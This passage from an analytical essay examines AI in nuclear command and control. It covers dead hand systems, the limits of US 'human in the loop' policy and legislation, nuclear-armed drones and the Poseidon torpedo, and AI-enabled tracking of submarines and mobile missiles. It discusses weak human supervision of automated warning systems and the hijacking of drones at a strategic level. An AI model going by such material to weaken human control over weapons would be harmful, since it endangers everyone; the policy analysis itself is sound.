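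A change of wording does not explain the pattern. For the second experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. This could have weakened the effect there, but the MPs read the milder wording too. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a machine, or may have thought that automation would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The experiment tested neither idea. The sample was also small, so a difference of 9 points amounts to only about ten MPs.

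The scenario told participants that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the automated system was on, so they had no reason to doubt that it existed. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt could weaken such a threat and leave the question to future research. Their experiments therefore measure how people respond to a proven automated threat, and leave untested the 2019 objection that a state would struggle to prove one. The history of Perimeter supports the objection, since even former Soviet insiders disagree about whether that system was ever deployed.

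### The case for an American dead hand

In 2019 the defense analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider its own dead hand system. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave much less time to respond to a first strike, which could cripple the command system before the president ordered retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the country may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence" to keep its deterrent credible. They later repeated the case in a second article.

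Depp and Scharre reply that the United States has safer ways to deal with these weapons and should strengthen its second-strike forces instead of "gambling humanity's future on an algorithm". They think current Pentagon policy already appears to prohibit a dead hand, but they want the government to say so explicitly. They would also rule out a standing launch order that depends in part on an algorithm.

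Their reply is convincing only if "second-strike forces" includes communications. Lowther and McGiffin worry that nobody would be able to give the order, and more submarines would not solve this. The 2019 paper suggests some remedies that could, such as uncrewed aircraft that stay aloft for long periods and relay messages when satellites fail, or networks that repair themselves after an attack. These use automation to deliver a human order, and if they failed, the result would be much less dangerous than a mistaken launch.

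Another alternative is to delegate launch authority. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan authorized subordinates to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. Delegation also protects against the loss of the leadership, but it increases the risk that an officer will launch without good reason.

An American dead hand could also be more dangerous than Perimeter, depending on what triggered it. Perimeter reportedly waited for a nuclear explosion. A system designed to save time by acting on warning alone would be exposed to every false alarm from its sensors.

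### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The Pentagon first formally committed to human control in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy. In it, the Pentagon promised that a human would take part in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending nuclear use. Britain made a similar pledge that year, and the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement on maintaining human control.

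Depp and Scharre welcome the American commitment but ask which actions count as "critical". The term might cover only the actions of the people immediately around the president, or also those of analysts much further down the chain. An officer could hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack without understanding the data behind it, in which case the officer would be in the loop but contribute no judgment.

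Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green also ask how much of the underlying data people should have to review, and whether their job is to help with the analysis or only to step in when the software fails. People are bad at the second role because few can watch a machine for hours and then suddenly take over correctly. They consider "fueling" a more accurate alert than "preparing to launch", just as "flash" would have been more accurate than "launch" on Petrov's screen.

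Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green raise a "dual algorithm" rule as one safeguard. It is modeled on the American practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor. Engineers would train two AI systems separately, with different algorithms and data. This would help against spoofing and some errors. But both systems would probably have to learn from simulated attacks, and if the simulations shared a wrong assumption, the systems could make the same mistake.

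### From policy to law

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the agreement a valuable first step but say much work remains. Horowitz's list of states that have made such a commitment does not include Russia, which has the dead hand system.

Depp and Scharre had also argued for a law, because a later administration can reverse a policy. In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey proposed an amendment that would have made it national policy to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Senate set it aside without adopting it at that point (Congressional Record, 2024).

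Congress passed narrower language that December in Section 1638 of the annual defense act. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the text, which says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The text does not mention informing those decisions. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, explains that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications. The section's official title calls it a "Sense of Congress", which usually expresses an opinion and does not impose a ban.

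In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill with a stricter rule, which would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. As of mid-October, the House had passed its own version of the bill, but the Senate version was still the committee's draft, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

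Rules that cover only the final decision might not exclude a system like Perimeter. In most accounts, Perimeter's machinery determined who could launch, and an officer then decided whether to do so. A government could build a similar system and still truthfully say that a human made the launch decision. To exclude such a system, an agreement would also have to cover the transfer of launch authority.

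Other proposals deal with the systems around the launch decision. Horowitz suggests that the United States and China could agree to keep humans involved in early warning, since both want to avoid an accidental war. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct regular, independent "fail-safe reviews" of how its systems could contribute to accidental or unauthorized nuclear use, and to extend these reviews to AI. The reviews would be easier to start because rivals would not have to inspect each other's software, but for the same reason they would give other countries little reassurance.

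### AI in American nuclear systems by late 2026

By late 2026 the United States had begun using AI in work that supports nuclear decisions, but there was no public sign that it was using AI in the launch decision itself. In June Scharre and Depp wrote that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Their nuclear example was cybersecurity for the command system.

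NTI lists a broader range of uses across nuclear-armed states, including intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support. The two accounts are compatible because software the Pentagon adopts for conventional war can also shape what leaders believe in a nuclear crisis.

The use of AI seems likely to grow next in early warning. Agahi reports that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has announced plans for a system that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Human operators still interpret the warnings.

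All of these uses inform the president's decision. The 2022 commitment covered informing that decision, but Congress left that part out of the 2024 law. A president could make the final choice in person, as Congress expects, and still base it on an assessment that nobody had checked against the sensor data.

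## Nuclear-armed drones and the effects of conventional autonomous systems

A president can send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol before deciding whether to carry out a nuclear strike, whereas ordering the launch of a nuclear missile means that decision has been made. The drone could circle for days as a warning to an adversary, or wait near its targets in case an order came, and then fly home. Depp and Scharre consider this difference fundamental, so they object to nuclear drones even though nuclear missiles have always flown without crews.

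In their 2019 paper, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green distinguish launch platforms (submarines, bombers or launchers), which release the weapon, from delivery vehicles (missiles, bombs or torpedoes), which carry the warhead to its target and do not return. Launch platforms have traditionally had people aboard. Control of a drone bomber's warhead would depend on a radio link and onboard software from takeoff. Horowitz and colleagues add that a missile able to loiter while awaiting permission to strike would blur the distinction, since its launch would not necessarily mean an attack was imminent.

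### Endurance and control

The main attraction of a drone bomber is endurance. B-2 pilots have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. At those durations, an air force could keep one bomber constantly in the air with about two drone takeoffs a week, instead of four with crewed bombers. Refueling in flight could keep a drone up longer. The record for a refueled aircraft is 64 days, but a crewed Cessna light plane set it in 1958, so it is weak evidence of what a nuclear bomber could do.

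A bomber in the air is harder to destroy than one on a runway, and Horowitz accepts that uncrewed platforms could make a second strike more reliable for a country with few nuclear weapons. However, cheap drones would be easier to shoot down than expensive bombers, and longer patrols allow more time for something to fail.

The US military has lost control of several drones. In 2011 operators lost contact with an RQ-170 stealth drone over Afghanistan, and Iran ended up with it. In 2017 a small Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost communications. Engineers can encrypt a drone's link and program it to return home if the link fails, but neither of these drones returned. Two incidents don't show how often a nuclear-armed drone would be lost, and an air force would presumably take more care with one. But the RQ-170 was already highly sensitive,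 and the same accident with a warhead aboard could have given Iran a nuclear weapon.

Hackers threaten crewed bombers too, but a crew can disconnect a malfunctioning computer. An attacker could reach a drone through its radio link or the ground staff's maintenance software. Cutting the radio link would leave the maintenance software exposed and prevent the government from recalling the drone. The political scientist James Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), notes that malware that was hard to remove infected American MQ-1 and MQ-9 drones in the Middle East in 2011. Infecting a drone is much easier than steering it to a target, and Horowitz and colleagues treat a hijacked nuclear drone as an unlikely worst case.

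American officers have so far preferred to keep a crew on nuclear-armed aircraft. The Air Force's new B-21 bomber can carry nuclear weapons and will be able to fly some missions uncrewed. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said he liked having a person in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions. Horowitz says the United States decided not to pursue an uncrewed nuclear B-21. Depp and Scharre caution that Rand's view is not official policy. They want the Pentagon to rule out nuclear weapons on all recoverable uncrewed platforms, which would also give engineers clear guidance as larger drones enter service.

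Other countries may decide differently. In 2012 a Russian Air Force general said that Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

### Poseidon

Russia has gone further under water with Poseidon, formerly called Status-6, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. Vladimir Putin announced it in March 2018 as a response to American missile defenses, which cannot stop a weapon that travels through the sea. It is 24 meters long, with a reported range of 10,000 kilometers and a maximum depth of 1,000 meters, according to Nilsen (2026) in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*.

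Poseidon is a delivery vehicle, but Depp and Scharre point out that it could in principle go on patrol. Horowitz writes that it could in theory wait for years near the American coast. It is unclear how Russia means to use it.

Another problem is that Poseidon is much slower than an intercontinental missile, which takes about half an hour to reach its target. At its reported maximum speed of 70 knots (nautical miles an hour), Poseidon would take about 41 hours to travel the 2,900 nautical miles to New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. The trip would take about 57 hours from Bear Island in the Barents Sea and about 10.5 hours from Bermuda.

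Nilsen describes Poseidon as a weapon for use after the first exchange of nuclear warheads, when leaders might be trying hardest to end the war. If Russia launched one from the Denmark Strait and agreed to a ceasefire 24 hours later, the torpedo would have traveled 1,680 nautical miles and would still be more than 17 hours from New York. If Russia could not recall it, its leaders would have to either admit that a nuclear strike was on the way or hide it while they negotiated. Launching near Bermuda would shorten the travel time but bring the carrier submarine closer to American defenses.

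If leaders could reliably recall the torpedo, its slow journey would be an advantage, because they would have many hours to change their minds. But radio works poorly under water, so the order might not arrive, and a torpedo that can receive orders from outside is also easier to hack.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expected Poseidon to reassure Russian leaders only slightly about their deterrent, because a torpedo cannot reach inland command centers or missile bases. They thought it might matter more at sea, where Russian leaders might be more willing to use a nuclear weapon if they believed Poseidon could get past an aircraft carrier's defenses. Fear of this could restrain NATO or lead it to threaten a response in kind.

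On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had for the first time launched a Poseidon from a submarine and started its reactor, which propelled it for a time (Liang and Karamitsu 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*). Three days later Russia launched the Khabarovsk, the first of three planned submarines built for Poseidon. The submarine can reportedly carry six. Military blogs reported that it began sea trials on 17 August 2026, but Russian officials and state media had not confirmed this.

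The torpedo was not yet in service that summer. On 26 July Putin told sailors that it was in the final stage of preparation and would soon go on combat duty, according to *DE* (2026), an item in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta about British press coverage. The head of the navy said the same day that the fleet had a Poseidon carrier. He probably meant the Belgorod, an older submarine that has carried the weapon for tests.

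These events show progress with the reactor and the submarines but reveal almost nothing about the software. Poseidon is autonomous in the sense that it travels without a crew, as a ballistic missile does. The idea that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces comes from a 2016 Russian article. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputes this idea and expects Poseidon to take simple, fairly direct routes because they are more reliable. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target. Reuters noted in *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) that few details had been confirmed by the time of the 2025 test.

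### Finding missiles and submarines

Autonomous systems without nuclear weapons could still weaken deterrence by exposing the forces a country would use to retaliate. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy because weapons were growing more accurate and sensors better at finding hidden forces. In the 2019 paper's account of their argument, robotics and AI could track nuclear forces in real time and guide fast, precise strikes against them, which strategists call counterforce attacks.

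Horowitz and colleagues doubt that the sensors would be good enough. For mobile missiles, they say, Lieber and Press rely on satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping from a distance. At 40 kilometers an hour, a modest speed chosen for illustration, a launcher could travel 16 kilometers between passes. An attacker would have to follow every launcher through these gaps, despite decoys and concealment, and get a weapon to each before it moved again. Horowitz and colleagues also object that the argument depends on all the attacker's sensors and data links working. That is more plausible in a surprise attack than in a conventional war that escalates, where the defender would already be jamming or destroying them.

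Submarines are even harder to track. An attacker would first have to place sensors wherever a submarine might be. Cheap drones have little room for power or large sensors, so each can detect a submarine only at short range, and covering even a small area of ocean would require a great many of them. Underwater drones also run out of battery power, so others must take over. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine.

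When a sensor detects something, the attacker has to confirm that it is a missile submarine and share its position. Underwater signals travel only short distances and carry little data. Relays on the surface or in the air reach farther, but the defender can jam them, and the attacker may lose the submarine after even a brief interruption.

The attacker then has to bring a weapon within range. In the open ocean the nearest armed ship or aircraft may be far away, and the drones would have to track the submarine until help arrived. The process can take hours or even days. Arming the drones would save time, but the attacker would still have to coordinate them over poor communications. To disarm a country, the attacker would also need to hit all its submarines at nearly the same time, before the first attack alerted the others.

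Some invented numbers show how the difficulties add up. Suppose that a country has four missile submarines at sea and that the attacker must complete five tasks for each: detect it, identify it, locate it precisely, keep track of it and hit it. If every task has a 90% chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of destroying all four is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

Even with a 99% chance of success at each task, there would be an 18% chance that at least one submarine survived. But the results might not be independent. A breakthrough that exposed one submarine would probably expose the others too, which would greatly improve the attacker's chances.

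An attacker would need fewer sensors at chokepoints, narrow waters that submarines have to pass through. Horowitz and colleagues write that only Chinese and British submarines must use them to threaten their main targets. They answer this concern by pointing out that China also has mobile land-based missiles, and that Rear Admiral John Gower of Britain thinks monitoring the British routes would still take many sensors. Their answer about China depends on mobile missiles being safe, which Lieber and Press also dispute. Britain has no land-based missiles as a backup.

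Johnson cites Gower's more worrying point that a fairly even spread of sensors might allow a workable search of the open ocean without covering all of it. Johnson acknowledges that experts disagree about whether any of this is feasible, and thinks current long-range drones are too slow to trail a submarine.

Newer work has not settled the dispute. In 2026 Horowitz wrote that sensors placed in advance between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could warn of passing submarines, and that a US Navy program called Task Force Ocean sought to train software to track them better than people can. But he still doubts that drones will make the oceans transparent enough, because this would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

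The technical studies he cites for these doubts date from 2016 to 2019. AI has improved greatly since then, which should help most with distinguishing submarines from background noise and coordinating many drones. It helps less with battery life or the range of signals in seawater.

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, covers the wider subject of AI and nuclear weapons in the rivalry among the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz lists it in a growing literature on AI and strategic stability. He thinks the arguments in that literature that AI is dangerous generally rest on strong negative assumptions about how uncertainty will affect weapons and doctrine.

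### The fear of being found

A government may react dangerously to the fear that an adversary can find its submarines, even if the adversary cannot. In the illustration, an attacker has a 12% chance of destroying all four submarines. It would almost certainly hold back, because there is an 88% chance that at least one would survive to retaliate, but the 12% risk of losing the whole force may be enough to alarm the defender's leaders. They might raise alert levels or let commanders launch without further orders, and either step would make an accidental war more likely.

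An exaggerated fear of this kind is also hard to correct. A submarine crew may not know whether anyone is following it, and the other country has good reason to keep its tracking methods secret.

Johnson gives the example of American underwater drones programmed to threaten only China's conventionally armed attack submarines. Chinese commanders might still fear for their missile submarines, because China has few. If the prediction about insecure states is right, such fears would also make risky automation in nuclear forces more attractive.

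### War at machine speed

Autonomous systems may also speed up conventional war. An aircraft that detects and avoids air defenses faster than a human pilot is more likely to complete its mission. Many such advantages across a force could let a military act faster than enemy commanders can respond. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human decisions a "battlefield singularity". Leaders who fear losing before they understand what is happening might strike first.

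Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation could also give leaders more time. The Pentagon's Project Maven used AI to analyze video from drones, and similar tools could show leaders that no surprise attack was coming. An adversary who knew that leaders had these tools would have less reason to try one. But sensors good enough to provide this reassurance might also be good enough to find the adversary's mobile missiles.

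Horowitz later added that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This is a good reply to the claim that speed would catch governments without a plan. It is less convincing if governments fear that an attack will disable the command system they need to carry out the plan.

Johnson is more pessimistic. He agrees that commanders should want to keep control, but thinks competition may overcome their caution and lead states to field AI before it is reliable. He quotes former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, who said the United States would not let machines decide to use lethal force but might have to reconsider how to compete if rivals did. Horowitz puts more weight on militaries' desire for equipment that works.

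Johnson also concedes that war was speeding up before AI and would probably have kept speeding up without it. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about faster war in general than as evidence of how much danger AI adds.

### Conventional imbalance

A state that expects to lose a conventional war may turn to nuclear weapons. The Eisenhower administration relied on them in the 1950s to offset the larger armies of the Soviet bloc. Russia and Pakistan have indicated that they might use limited nuclear strikes to end a war they were losing. If swarms of autonomous weapons gave one country a decisive advantage, its nuclear-armed opponent would have more reason to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Russian strategists wrote as early as 2009 that robotic systems could one day match the battlefield effect of nuclear weapons.

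The 2019 paper also describes how autonomous systems could have the opposite effect. Commercial companies drive much of the progress in AI and robotics, so weaker countries can acquire the technology more easily than stealth aircraft or advanced jet engines. If this narrowed the conventional gap, some countries might rely less on their nuclear weapons. Which effect prevails would depend on the rivals. Cheap drones that help a weaker country defend its border would reduce the pressure on it, but would do little to protect its leaders from a richer opponent's long-range strikes.

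### Accidents and hackers

Some command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and an autonomous weapon could strike one of them by mistake. A self-spreading cyber weapon could also enter nuclear networks by mistake. Either could lead the country under attack to conclude that a nuclear first strike had begun.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green do not directly dispute this danger. In his 2026 article, Horowitz admits that shared command systems complicate his claim that a rapid conventional defeat need not undermine deterrence. Johnson thinks the United States and its Chinese or Russian opponent would each have strong reasons to deliberately attack the other's shared systems early in a war. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore remove only part of the danger.

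A third country could also cause such an attack on purpose during a limited war between two nuclear-armed enemies, by hacking one side's autonomous weapon and redirecting it at the other's strategic forces. Horowitz and colleagues give no example of this happening, and the hacker would have to take control of a military system in the middle of a war. But the hacker would not have to stay hidden for long, because the country under attack might have only minutes to work out who was responsible before deciding whether to retaliate.
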